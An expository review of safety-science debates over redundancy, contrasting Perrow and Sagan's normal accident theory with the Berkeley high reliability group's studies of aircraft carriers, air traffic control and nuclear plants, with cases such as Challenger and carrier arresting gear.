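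Some evidence also supports the model in which guards perform better when there are more of them. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, that they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A force that expected to win would be more likely to stay and fight. But Bunn also gave further arguments for Sagan's side. Managers who need more guards quickly may check recruits less carefully, hold down pay or make existing guards work longer hours. Interviews suggested that all three were happening at some plants after 2001.

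No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn expected the answer to vary between sites and countries. He proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already ran, in which both sides carried weapons similar to those in laser tag. These exercises are a weak test of social loafing because the guards know when one is taking place, so they are unlikely to slacken as they might on an ordinary night.

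Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, reports that another commentator, Apostolakis, doubted whether guards are backups for one another at all, because a single guard cannot necessarily do the job. If stopping an attack takes five guards, only a sixth would be redundant. Bunn made the related point that a force large enough to defeat three attackers may be far too small to defeat ten, so extra guards can protect a site against larger attacks even when they add little against small ones.

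An economic model, *Redundancy and Reliability*, makes Sagan's argument about social loafing more precise. Each member of a team bears the cost of their own vigilance and makes less effort when the team grows. The larger team is more reliable only if a 1% rise in a member's chance of missing something lowers the marginal cost of vigilance by more than 1% (an elasticity greater than one). Members then gain little by relaxing further, so they relax only slightly, and the extra member more than makes up for it. If the elasticity is below one, everyone relaxes so much that the larger team is less reliable. Social loafing could therefore make a backup harmful, but whether it does depends on costs that would have to be measured in each workplace.

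Accidents that look like social loafing can have other explanations. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, discusses a 1994 incident in which American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to confirm independently what the helicopters were. He could not see them clearly and said only that he saw two helicopters, but the first pilot took this as confirmation, and each assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The check failed because of this misunderstanding, and neither pilot necessarily made less effort because he had a partner.

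Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because its makers had installed some switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman suspected that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, and that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find it. Another possible explanation is that the reviewers relied on the same drawings or the same mistaken assumption, which would make the accident a common-cause failure. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how carefully each reviewer looked.

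### Overcompensation and the Challenger launch

Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard seems to make the risk acceptable. Managers under pressure to produce may respond to a new backup by running a plant harder, which cancels some or all of the added safety. Sagan compared them to drivers who go faster in safer cars, and to parents who leave aspirin out of the medicine cabinet because the bottle has a childproof cap.

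Sagan's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings. The secondary ring was meant to hold if hot gas burned through the primary. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that unusually cold weather might stop the primary ring from sealing in time. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay. According to Sagan, they changed their minds when an official from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reminded them of the secondary ring. One manager later recalled asking what would happen if the engineers were right: "And the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat". The cold had stiffened both rings, and both failed.

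Sagan offered this as an alternative to two better-known explanations. The presidential commission that investigated the accident suggested that pressure to launch on time had led officials to stretch the safety rules. Sagan replied that the officials had known about the cold and discussed it that night under the existing rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed the rules themselves. She argued that NASA's procedures and engineering culture had produced a "normalization of deviance", in which officials accepted risky operations unless someone could prove they were extremely unsafe. The engineers lacked the data to prove it, so the managers followed the rules and approved the launch. Sagan objected that this does not explain why nobody asked for more time to collect data, or pressed for a delay until the afternoon, when the weather would probably have been warmer. His own explanation was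 that they trusted the secondary ring.

The managers changed their minds after being reminded of the backup, which supports Sagan. There is weaker evidence that the backup made them take a risk they would otherwise have refused, because they may have wanted to launch anyway and welcomed a respectable reason. Vaughan could also reply that officials based their faith in the secondary ring on years of tests, so it was part of the engineering culture she described. The two accounts are compatible if that culture taught people to treat the joint as safe and knowing about the backup settled their last doubts.

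Trusting the secondary ring would have been reasonable if the cold had threatened only the primary. As Sagan also observes, the managers overlooked the possibility that the cold would affect both rings. The Challenger accident therefore required common-cause failure as well as overcompensation.

Norman agreed with Sagan's three mechanisms and added a fourth. Conscientious workers often defeat safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket or writing down a password too long to remember. This could make an extra check useless or even harmful, but it can happen with a single safeguard as easily as with several.

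### A simulation of the three mechanisms

Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas by simulating a security system whose managers hire guards whenever the public thinks security is too low. According to the summary of the journal version (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), only common-cause failure reduced security. Social loafing wasted guards and made common-cause failure worse. Overcompensation did no harm on its own but left the system more vulnerable to common-cause failure.

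An earlier conference version gives the equations behind these results. Ghaffarzadegan starts with two sites that need ten guards and have eight. The managers can supervise only ten guards properly, and beyond ten, terrorists can infiltrate the force much more easily. Security improves when the managers begin hiring but falls again before reaching the target. The managers respond by hiring still more guards, whom they are even less able to supervise.

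The finding about social loafing depends on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so a large enough force can always make up for the lost effort. But in the model, effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than necessary, so 12 guards hired for a job that needs ten do the work of only 8.4. The force needs about 17 guards to match ten fully effective ones. If the simulated managers had stopped hiring at 12 or 15, they would have paid for more guards and received less security, as Sagan predicted.

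Overcompensation seems harmless in the simulation because the managers notice that security is falling and react before a disaster. They open new sites when they feel secure and cut back on risky work when they do not, so security stays close to the target. The officials who launched Challenger had no such warning that night. In longer runs of the model, the managers also keep expanding until the terrorists are strong enough to threaten them, however weak the terrorists were at the start.

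Ghaffarzadegan had no data from real guard forces, so these results show what follows from Sagan's ideas under particular assumptions. They do suggest a practical remedy for the most serious problem. When the simulated managers increased their capacity to supervise as they added guards, security reached the target and stayed there.

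## The case for redundancy from carriers and air traffic control

Perrow and Sagan drew most of their evidence from accidents and near misses. The Berkeley group watched ordinary work in organisations that, by Perrow's reasoning, should have had more accidents than they did. The researchers found backups almost everywhere, and training and command practices that seemed to keep those backups useful.

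### How the Berkeley group worked

The two schools began close together. According to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), Perrow and La Porte both served on a commission that President Carter requested after the Three Mile Island accident. La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the US Marine Corps, Rochlin had started out in physics, and Roberts was an organisational psychologist. From their own reading, the three concluded, like Perrow, that organisations working under such difficult conditions were bound to fail eventually, and they wanted to know why some had not.

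The high reliability researchers deliberately chose organisations that already seemed to succeed, and critics later attacked this choice. They began with the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, USS Enterprise and USS Carl Vinson. They later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Bourrier notes that they never counted NASA as a high reliability organisation.

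An organisation qualified as "high reliability" if it could have failed catastrophically many times but did not. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) explain in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* that the group judged this by relative measures, such as collisions per aircraft movement or power cuts per hour of service. Rochlin disliked the label because it suggested an absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

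The researchers had unusually good access to the carriers. Thomas Mercer, captain of the Carl Vinson, brought Roberts aboard in 1985 to learn how to make the ship's work safer and more reliable, according to Remembered Sky's *the carrier*. The project began with a one-day workshop on the ship, which people from the other organisations also attended. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later account of the research, Roberts recalls that managers from all the organisations felt they faced the same challenges.

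Over three years, the team went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One researcher might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned to launch and recover aircraft from the tower. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. They followed the two ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. The team soon found formal interviews and questionnaires of little use, because writing good questions requires knowing something about how the work is done.

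This kind of fieldwork can reveal checks that appear in no manual, but it has weaknesses as evidence. Bourrier points out that the group never fully described its methods. The researchers depended on the Navy for access and published their main article on carriers in the Navy's own journal, addressing it to their "gracious host". They also studied only parts of organisations. Flight operations are just one of a carrier's tasks, and Roberts acknowledges that the group could not say how much these operations contributed to the Navy's overall safety.

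Roberts also mentions that the researchers saw how the organisations worked in the 1980s but knew little about how they had come to work that way, so they may have failed to recognise practices that no longer served a purpose. She tells an apocryphal story about an American gun crew before the Second World War. One man stood to the side with his fist clenched each time the gun fired, and nobody knew why until a veteran explained that he was holding the horses. This problem matters particularly for redundancy, because an observer who sees three people checking the same setting may not know whether the third is preventing accidents or is there only because someone always has been.

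### Three kinds of redundancy on a carrier

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) argued that an aircraft carrier needs several kinds of redundancy even in peacetime. One officer described the conditions on board by telling them to imagine San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. Aircraft take off and land at the same time, live bombs lie about, and many of the crew are 20-year-olds who have never seen an aircraft up close.

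Technical redundancy means spare equipment for critical operations, such as extra computers and radar antennas. Warships carry as much of it as is feasible, and the researchers thought it was already well understood.

Supply redundancy means carrying extra aircraft and parts so that the ship can keep flying missions when some aircraft are under repair or lost. The spares make the ship a more dependable weapon but the deck more dangerous. Crews must move large aircraft in very little space, and bad parking can "lock" the deck so that nothing can move. One of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on the scale model that the ship's staff use and locked it so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side. Rochlin and colleagues said that carrying fewer aircraft and parts would considerably reduce the dangers of moving them. Although they defended redundancy, their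 example supports Perrow's point that a backup can cause trouble elsewhere in a system.

The group was most interested in decision or management redundancy, arrangements to ensure that critical decisions are correct and timely. These include cross-checks, in which several people verify the same decision, and ways to keep the ship running if a whole management unit fails. The strongest evidence for cross-checks comes from the equipment that stops aircraft as they land.

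### The arresting gear

An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching one of several cables on the deck with a hook on its tail. Arresting-gear engines below deck control how strongly the cables resist, and crews set them for each aircraft's weight and speed. If they set an engine for a heavier aircraft, the cable can pull the hook out, and if they set it for a lighter one, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

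The carriers in the study had four of these engines in separate compartments, and a separate team set each one by hand, so a slip by one team affected only one engine. Only a mistake in the control tower could make all four wrong together. To guard against that, the Navy had the tower and the landing signal officer on the flight deck both repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening.

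The constant talk on several channels at first seemed incoherent to the researchers. They came to realise that experienced crew listened for departures from the correct routine instead of following every word, and reacted to them almost instantly. This lets one person monitor a great deal of talk while doing another job. It probably works less well if a mistake sounds routine, such as a setting that would be correct for a different type of aircraft, because every listener could then miss it for the same reason.

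In April 1987 the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Each landing required setting four arresting-gear engines, so the crew had made about a million settings. Rochlin and colleagues found no record of a setting error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. On the Carl Vinson, a newer ship, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings.

Experienced flight-deck officers and chiefs estimated that six or seven serious errors of this kind had occurred in the whole American fleet over 20 years. From this the researchers estimated that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences. They compared this to the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight. At that rate, a ship that makes a million settings has about a 37% chance of having no serious errors. The Enterprise's clean record is therefore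 what one might expect from an average ship in a very reliable fleet, though the fleet estimate depends on people's memories.

The figures cannot show how many accidents the checking prevented, because the Navy did not record setting errors that people corrected in time. Suppose the teams chose a wrong setting once in 1,000 times and the listeners caught 999 of every 1,000 errors. One setting in a million would then stay wrong. The same would be true if the teams erred once in 100,000 times and the listeners caught nine errors in ten. But in a million settings, the listeners would have caught 999 errors in the first case and nine in the second.

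The arresting gear is good evidence that people can do a heavily checked task very reliably, and that a dozen checkers don't necessarily make one another careless. It is weaker evidence against Perrow's theory as a whole, because a wrong setting is a familiar error with a known remedy, but Perrow worried most about failures that interact in ways nobody has thought to check.

### Spare capacity and cross-trained people

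Having many people check the work helps when someone makes a mistake, but a ship must also keep working when a whole unit cannot function. A carrier has little room for duplicate departments, so the Navy relied heavily on people who already had other jobs. It used two strategies that Rochlin and colleagues took from a 1986 article by Allan Lerner.

The strategy of "stressing the survivor" keeps every unit below full capacity so that if one fails, the others can absorb its work. Suppose three equal teams share a job and each normally works at 60% of capacity. If one drops out, the other two can do all the work at 90%. If each team normally works at 80%, the remaining two would have to work at 120%, and some of the work would not get done. In general, *n* equal units can cover the loss of one only if each normally works at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. The limit is 50% for two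 units, 67% for three and 80% for five.

The researchers gave the ship's bridge as an example, after watching a drill in which it took simulated casualties. Such a backup is easy to lose, because unused capacity looks like waste on a calm day and a manager can remove it by giving each team more to do.

Mobilising reserves means training people with other jobs to take over a task in an emergency. The carriers used this strategy more. Most officers and many senior enlisted sailors knew several jobs besides their own. Fairly junior officers made crucial decisions in the Combat Direction Center, from which the ship fights. The centre was in one vulnerable place and the ship had no second one, but each of its tasks had a backup somewhere in the group of ships. For example, people on the carrier, in a radar aircraft or on another ship could all direct the fighters. These backups overlap rather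 than duplicate one another, so a single fire or hit is less likely to disable them all.

Old technology could also serve as a backup. Operators read advanced radar displays but wrote down the data with grease pencils, and crews checked the arresting-gear indicators by hand. Dekker and colleagues report that this mixture let work continue without electricity. It also kept sailors in practice at skills they would need if the newer equipment failed.

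The reserves came partly from high turnover, which would normally seem dangerous. Almost the whole crew of a carrier changed every 40 months or so, and about half of the officers left each year. One junior officer complained that the Navy moved people on once they had learned 90% of a job. The researchers still credited this turnover with making the ships more effective. People arrived with experience of other ships and posts, and almost everyone was both teaching and learning. The researchers thought that stable, routine work could lead to complacency, and that newcomers' questions helped to prevent it.

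This explanation is plausible, but the turnover also caused problems. Improvements were often lost when the people who had made them left, and the arrival of inexperienced people in critical jobs could cause confusion. The group found that air traffic control and electricity companies instead stressed long training, stable teams and accumulated experience, so high turnover is not necessary for reliability. In all these organisations, people knew enough about one another's work to help when something went wrong.

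### Authority that shifts with the tempo

*Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), by La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes how colleagues back up air traffic controllers as the work becomes harder. In light traffic, controllers work under ordinary supervision and follow standard procedures. In heavy traffic, colleagues gather around the controller at the busiest screen and point out dangers, such as aircraft that may come too close to each other, while the controller continues to direct traffic. Supervisors also help, rather than just giving orders.

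The extra people back up the controller's attention, and they arrive when it is most likely to fail. This takes fewer people than having several watch every screen all day, and it may also reduce social loafing, since the helpers can see that the danger is real. But it requires colleagues who can leave their own work, and nobody can if all the screens are busy at once. Fixed rules give controllers a further margin. Rochlin and colleagues mention the rule that aircraft must stay five miles apart, which leaves time for someone to notice and correct a mistake.

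La Porte and Consolini identified similar changes on the carriers. In routine periods, rank and written procedures govern the work. When the tempo is high, people defer to whoever has the relevant skill and information, even if that person is junior. In some kinds of emergency, everyone switches to rehearsed roles. Roberts describes senior managers who watch these decisions from a distance and step in only if something is about to go wrong.

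Events on a flight deck can move too fast for a sailor to ask permission, so even the lowest-ranking person there has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a serious danger. Superiors may later criticise the decision, but they don't punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly praise a correct call. Planning the next day's flights is also less hierarchical than the researchers had expected. Officers from different units argue over what is possible and resist demands that would endanger their own people, and a superior settles the matter only if they can't agree.

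Shifting authority is the group's best answer to Perrow's claim that no organisation can be both centralised enough for tight coupling and decentralised enough for complexity. Carrier crews switched between the two forms of authority as needed, and knew how to do so from long practice. But the switch depends on someone recognising that the situation is no longer routine. Heavy traffic is easy to see on a radar screen, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor, so they could not know what expertise they needed. The answer is therefore stronger for visible overload than for hidden interactions.

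### Attentive coordination

Roberts (1990), in *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, argued that existing research on organisations gave little help in understanding how a potentially dangerous organisation could operate safely. She used nuclear-powered carriers as her example and took up Perrow's two dimensions directly. Dekker and colleagues list the strategies that she identified:

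| Problem | How the carriers countered it |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Continuous training, jobs designed to keep functions separate, direct sources of information |
| Tight coupling | Redundancy, differences of rank, bargaining between units |
| Both together | Redundancy, accountability, responsibility, a culture of reliability |

The remedies listed for complexity alone on the carriers were training, direct information and keeping functions apart, but not redundancy. This is close to Perrow's view that tightly coupled systems need backups planned in advance, while complex systems suffer from unseen connections. Roberts and Perrow disagree more about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, since Roberts thought redundancy helped there if people also took responsibility for the result.

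Communication on the carriers was highly redundant. Roberts counted 20 communication devices, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice. The ships also had a "buddy system", in which a second crew member watched what the first was doing. Either arrangement could fail in the way Sagan describes, because 20 devices can cause confusion and a buddy can assume that the other person has everything under control.

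Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, suggested why this might happen less often on a well-run flight deck. The psychologist Karl Weick had joined the Berkeley researchers early in the project. He and Roberts argued that reliable performance depends on "heedful interrelating", meaning that people carefully fit their actions to those of others. Each person contributes, pictures how the contributions connect, and adjusts what they do to the needs of the joint task. Weick and Roberts expected more errors when people do this less carefully.

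For example, a sailor may report an engine setting just to complete a step. A more heedful sailor knows that others will rely on the report and repeats it if nobody acknowledges it. Both follow the same formal procedure, but the heedful sailor provides a much better check. Heed was missing in the friendly-fire incident over Iraq that Carroll discusses, where two pilots were supposed to identify the helicopters independently but each assumed that the other had done so.

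Weick developed the point in an essay on the 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire, which killed 13 firefighters. If each member of a group knows everyone's role, any of them can take over a role that somebody has left. This knowledge is then a form of redundancy, because several people hold it.

These ideas are more precise than telling people to pay attention, but the carrier research illustrates them without testing them. Weick and Roberts predicted that more heed would mean fewer errors. To test this, researchers would have to measure crews' heed without knowing their error counts, then compare the two. Otherwise they could easily call a crew heedful because it has had no accident.

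### The conditions for useful redundancy

The group never claimed that adding people or machines is enough. Roberts writes that redundancy, mechanical control and impressive technology do not by themselves keep high reliability organisations reliable. The organisations also need a culture in which people keep noticing what is happening and what they may have missed. According to Dekker and colleagues, La Porte went further in 1996, concluding that the features the group had found might be necessary but not sufficient, and that other organisations could not simply copy them.

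The carrier study's most direct evidence concerns training. The researchers followed one ship whose preparation for deployment the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. They succeeded, though the referees adjusted the evaluation for them, and Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The ship still had its formal structure and backup equipment, but its people had practised less together. Rochlin and colleagues also thought that a difficult exercise, which combined parts of two normal ones, might have contributed to the grounding of the Enterprise, the ship with the excellent arresting-gear record, on Bishop Rock off San Diego.

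People who back one another up must also understand one another's jobs. A dozen listeners are of little use if only one knows the correct setting. The researchers attributed the arresting-gear record both to the number of checks and to this shared knowledge. This knowledge takes time to acquire, because much of what a carrier's crew knows is not in any manual and differs from ship to ship.

Anyone who notices a problem must then be free to act. The flight deck uses the rule that any one inspector can stop a launch, which can produce many false alarms. If 12 people each independently objected to 5% of safe landings, at least one would object to 46% of them. The rule is practical only if false alarms are much rarer than this, which again requires training. Superiors must also accept some unnecessary stops, because sailors who expect punishment for a false alarm may stay silent when the danger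 is real. Dekker and colleagues report that the organisations in the study rewarded people for reporting errors, and that members were unusually willing to report them.

Leaders make these conditions possible when they put safety first and pay for it. According to Understanding Society, leaders must hold this priority themselves to communicate it clearly and consistently to everyone else. This can be difficult even on the carriers, which the group admired. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit it was not ready until the situation was already very dangerous. They worried that it would try to maintain the same pace of operations with less money for training at sea.

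The Navy also had a reason to pay for backups that most employers don't have, because it expected to lose equipment, people and even whole command posts in battle. The researchers noted that redundancy meant for combat often contributed to safety in peacetime. A civilian organisation has to justify the same spare capacity and cross-trained staff as protection against accidents that may never happen.

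## Where the two sides really disagree

*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) credits Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* with starting the debate between Perrow and the Berkeley group. Sagan called the Berkeley view optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic, argued that they contradicted each other on crucial points, and concluded that the near misses with American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's view better.

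### The 1994 exchange

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a symposium on Sagan's book, with contributions from La Porte, Rochlin, Perrow and Sagan. La Porte called his reply "A Strawman Speaks Up". Mascini (1998) writes in *Risky Information* that much of the argument was about whether Sagan had stated high reliability theory correctly.

La Porte denied that his Berkeley group was competing with Perrow. He saw its research as a follow-up to Perrow's, and he and Rochlin defended this view in a rejoinder to Perrow. According to Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) in *HRO and RE*, the group accepted that normal accidents happen and that the conditions Perrow described are real. But it reasoned that such accidents should then be more common than they are, and it set out to explain why they are not.

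Perrow did not accept that high reliability theory grew out of his own theory. His contribution, later reprinted as *The limits of safety* (Perrow, 2006), was subtitled "the enhancement of a theory of accidents", which instead credited Sagan's book with building on his work. He also suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", meaning they had become too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

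The group's closeness to the people it studied may well have influenced its explanation of why the carriers did well, but it could hardly have changed the number of aircraft that landed safely. Perrow and Sagan had the opposite weakness, because they relied mostly on documents, many written after something had gone wrong. Such documents contain little about the days when the same people coped and the same backups worked.

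### What each side claims about accidents

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the two sides addressed different questions. Perrow held that nobody can rule out a serious accident in a complex, tightly coupled system. The Berkeley group asked how some organisations have so few. Suppose 400 reactors each have one chance in 10,000 of a serious accident in any year. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one accident somewhere is about 63%. If better management makes each reactor ten times safer, the chance falls to about 10%, though it reaches 63% again if the reactors run for 250 years. Better management can therefore make accidents much rarer even if one is bound to happen eventually.

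Each side has made claims that the other could accept. Schulman (2021), a member of the high reliability school, writes that error is "still a possibility, if not an ongoing fact of life" in organisations that run hazardous systems. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes high reliability theory as only "somewhat competing" with his own. High reliability theorists would also accept the article's classification of the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters as avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers, not true system accidents.

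The two sides disagree about whether good organisation can prevent accidents that nobody foresaw. Perrow accepted that managers can prevent component failure accidents, but he thought system accidents come from the design and would still happen however much training people had. The Berkeley group thought people who understand one another's work and can shift authority quickly will catch at least some unexpected interactions before they spread.

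The two sides also draw different conclusions about policy. Perrow wanted society to abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scale them back, or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled. The Berkeley findings suggest spending more on training and spare capacity. Which course is better depends partly on how much risk people should accept in exchange for electricity or defence, which cannot be determined from accident records.

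The disagreement about redundancy is easier to resolve because much of it is factual. According to *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021), high reliability theorists value a backup because it takes over when the first part or person fails, while normal accident theorists worry that both may depend on the same thing. Researchers can count how often backups take over and how often a shared dependency makes both fail.

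### Whether either theory could be proved wrong

Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash shows that Perrow is right, or whether the fall in crashes over the years shows that the Berkeley group is right. A supporter of Perrow can attribute a safe record to luck, and a supporter of the Berkeley group can say that an organisation had stopped behaving like a high reliability organisation before its accident. If these explanations are always available, no safety record could disprove either theory.

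In a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled each industry was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. For example, if air traffic control had few accidents, he would conclude that it could not be very complex, and then look for evidence of that. He said that a proper test would need more rigorous concepts and would have to use systems he had not already examined.

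Leveson and colleagues thought the chart failed a simple test. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in the most dangerous cell, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining and oil refining, which they place in safer parts of the chart, have killed many people. But Perrow predicted that accidents in mines would mostly be component failures, not that mines would be safe, so a fair test would compare how often each industry has system accidents. People would also have to rate each system's complexity and coupling from its design, without knowing its accident record. Leveson and colleagues recommend rating individual designs anyway, since two nuclear plants can differ a great deal.

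Luck can also be measured to some extent by counting narrow escapes. After a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. According to *Accidents, Normal*, they were not because they lacked other conditions for disaster, such as an unfavourable wind or a crowded neighbourhood without warning. An organisation that owes its clean record to luck should have many such escapes, while a skilled one should have few, or many dangerous faults that somebody caught in time.

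High reliability theory's basic definition is too loose. Roberts defined a high reliability organisation as one that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any hazardous organisation would meet this definition. A plant that could blow up at any second has 86,400 chances to do so each day, so it could qualify even if it had an accident every day. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities, though they give no figures.

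Bourrier offers a better way to define the term. In her account, the founders meant organisations that society does not permit to fail. This definition does not depend on an organisation's record, so a researcher could choose organisations that face this demand, see which meet it, and check whether those have more of the practices the Berkeley group admired. Some would turn out to be unreliable, and comparing them with the reliable ones could show that the theory's explanation is wrong.

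Mascini tried to test one prediction. On his reading, high reliability theory says that people in a "culture of reliability" put safety ahead of all other goals, while normal accident theory says that other loyalties will often get in the way. He analysed 208 reports of accidents and near misses that employees of a large factory wrote between 1990 and 1995. The writers judged the person they held responsible more harshly the less closely they worked with that person. They were also milder when the event had left visible damage or injury, which made the colleague more likely to be held to account. Mascini concluded that the results favoured normal accident theory.

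His study shows that friendship and fear of conflict can bias accident reports, which can make error counts based on them unreliable. It is weaker evidence against high reliability theory, because nobody had claimed that this factory had a culture of reliability. A stronger test would have used an aircraft carrier or a control centre that the Berkeley group had already praised, because the theory's defenders could not then have dismissed the result for that reason.

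### How each side chose its cases

Leveson and colleagues point out that the Berkeley researchers selected on the dependent variable, meaning they chose organisations by the outcome they wanted to explain. If 90 out of 100 organisations with excellent records use elaborate cross-checks, but so do 90 out of 100 with terrible records, the comparison gives no evidence that cross-checks work.

Studying only successful organisations made sense for the group's first question. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, the researchers wanted to know whether any high-risk organisations operated nearly without error, and one good example is enough to answer that. They then asked how such organisations prevented errors, and for this they also needed organisations that did worse. Roberts had sorted organisations by how risky their technology was and how reliably they worked, so she had a way to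 find some. She also recalls that the research grew out of an interest in catastrophes, including the collapse of a hotel walkway in 1981. Pairing each success with a comparable failure would have been harder, though, because a company that has just had a disaster is unlikely to welcome observers.

Perrow's cases have the same defect in reverse. In *Accidents, Normal* he complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, and nobody looks at the plants that had both conditions and no accident. This is a good criticism, but it applies equally to a theory built from accidents. Many plants have backups that could interact in unexpected ways, and a collection of disasters cannot show how often those backups do harm.

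Comparing organisations that use similar technology avoids both problems. Bourrier did this at four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon. Workers departed from the formal procedures often at some plants and seldom at others, which she traced to how each plant was organised. She studied informal adjustments, not accidents, but researchers could use the same approach to compare plants with more and fewer backups.

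### The engineers' objection to both schools

Leveson and colleagues, most of whom are engineers, think that the two sides were talking about different kinds of system. They also think that both sides wrongly assumed that accidents begin with something failing. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost during its descent. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, as its engineers had expected. The software followed its specification, treated the signal as a sign of landing, and shut down the engines too early. Every part worked as designed, so a spare leg or a second computer running the same software would not have helped.

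Dulac and colleagues also question whether the Berkeley cases were as dangerous as the group claimed. Rochlin and colleagues had counted the aircraft carrier among organisations that work under "tight coupling and severe time pressure". But a carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited connections between them, and their spacing rules add slack. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that such organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, which is hard to reconcile with interactions that nobody can foresee. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good record of these simple, loosely coupled systems supports Perrow.

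If they are right, both schools could be correct about redundancy, but for different systems and kinds of failure. Backups protect a loosely coupled system well against random failures, such as a sailor setting the wrong weight, but they do little against a design mistake in a complex, tightly coupled system, and may make it worse.

The Berkeley group has some answers. Air traffic control is loosely coupled because controllers maintain the distance between aircraft in bad weather and heavy traffic. Creating that slack is an achievement of the organisation, even if Perrow can also count the result as support for his theory. The group also studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which Leveson and colleagues leave out of their list of the Berkeley cases. Nuclear plants are in Perrow's most dangerous cell, but Diablo Canyon does not prove much, because most nuclear plants have never had a serious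 accident, however they were managed.

Even if the Berkeley findings are sound, they may not transfer to other organisations. Leveson and colleagues note that air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years and that carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75, so their people had time to learn the work thoroughly. A company that keeps introducing new products lacks this advantage. Giving every sailor the power to stop a landing is also a good check only because stopping is safe on a carrier, where the aircraft usually has plenty of empty sky to return to. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

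Leveson and colleagues also argue that safety comes easily to a peacetime aircraft carrier because it has no competing goal, and that war would change this. The point is reasonable, but they support it poorly. They found no statistics comparing peace and war, and neither of their two examples of combat stress involves a carrier in combat. The Enterprise ran aground during an exercise off California, and the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, was a cruiser.

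Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered redundancy the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, for instance by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong cable. Such measures often make a system simpler. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive methods, a judgement based on Leveson's earlier book and not on new evidence. Perrow was closer to this position than they suggest, since redesign was one of the remedies he recommended for dangerous systems.

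### Attempts to combine the theories

Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, tried to break the deadlock between the two theories by asking how complexity and tight coupling affect the strategies organisations use to stay reliable, and how those strategies in turn affect complexity and coupling. He found that they sometimes conflict and sometimes reach similar conclusions about the same accident or safety problem.

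His approach suits redundancy because different backups change a system in different ways. The rule that keeps aircraft five miles apart loosens the coupling and adds few new connections. A second pump with an automatic switch adds connections, and the switch may act before an operator understands what is happening. A dozen people listening to the arresting-gear settings add a lot of talk but no new way for the machinery to fail. Perrow's objection therefore applies more strongly to the pump than to the listeners. Judging each backup separately helps a manager more than a general verdict would, although it doesn't show how large each effect is.

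Shrivastava and colleagues proposed that the theories describe different times in a system's life. A plant may be manageable in ordinary periods, when high reliability practices work, and become complex and tightly coupled as trouble builds. Perrow rejected this. According to Shrivastava and colleagues' reply, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), he maintained that complexity and coupling do not depend on the time of operation, and that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices.

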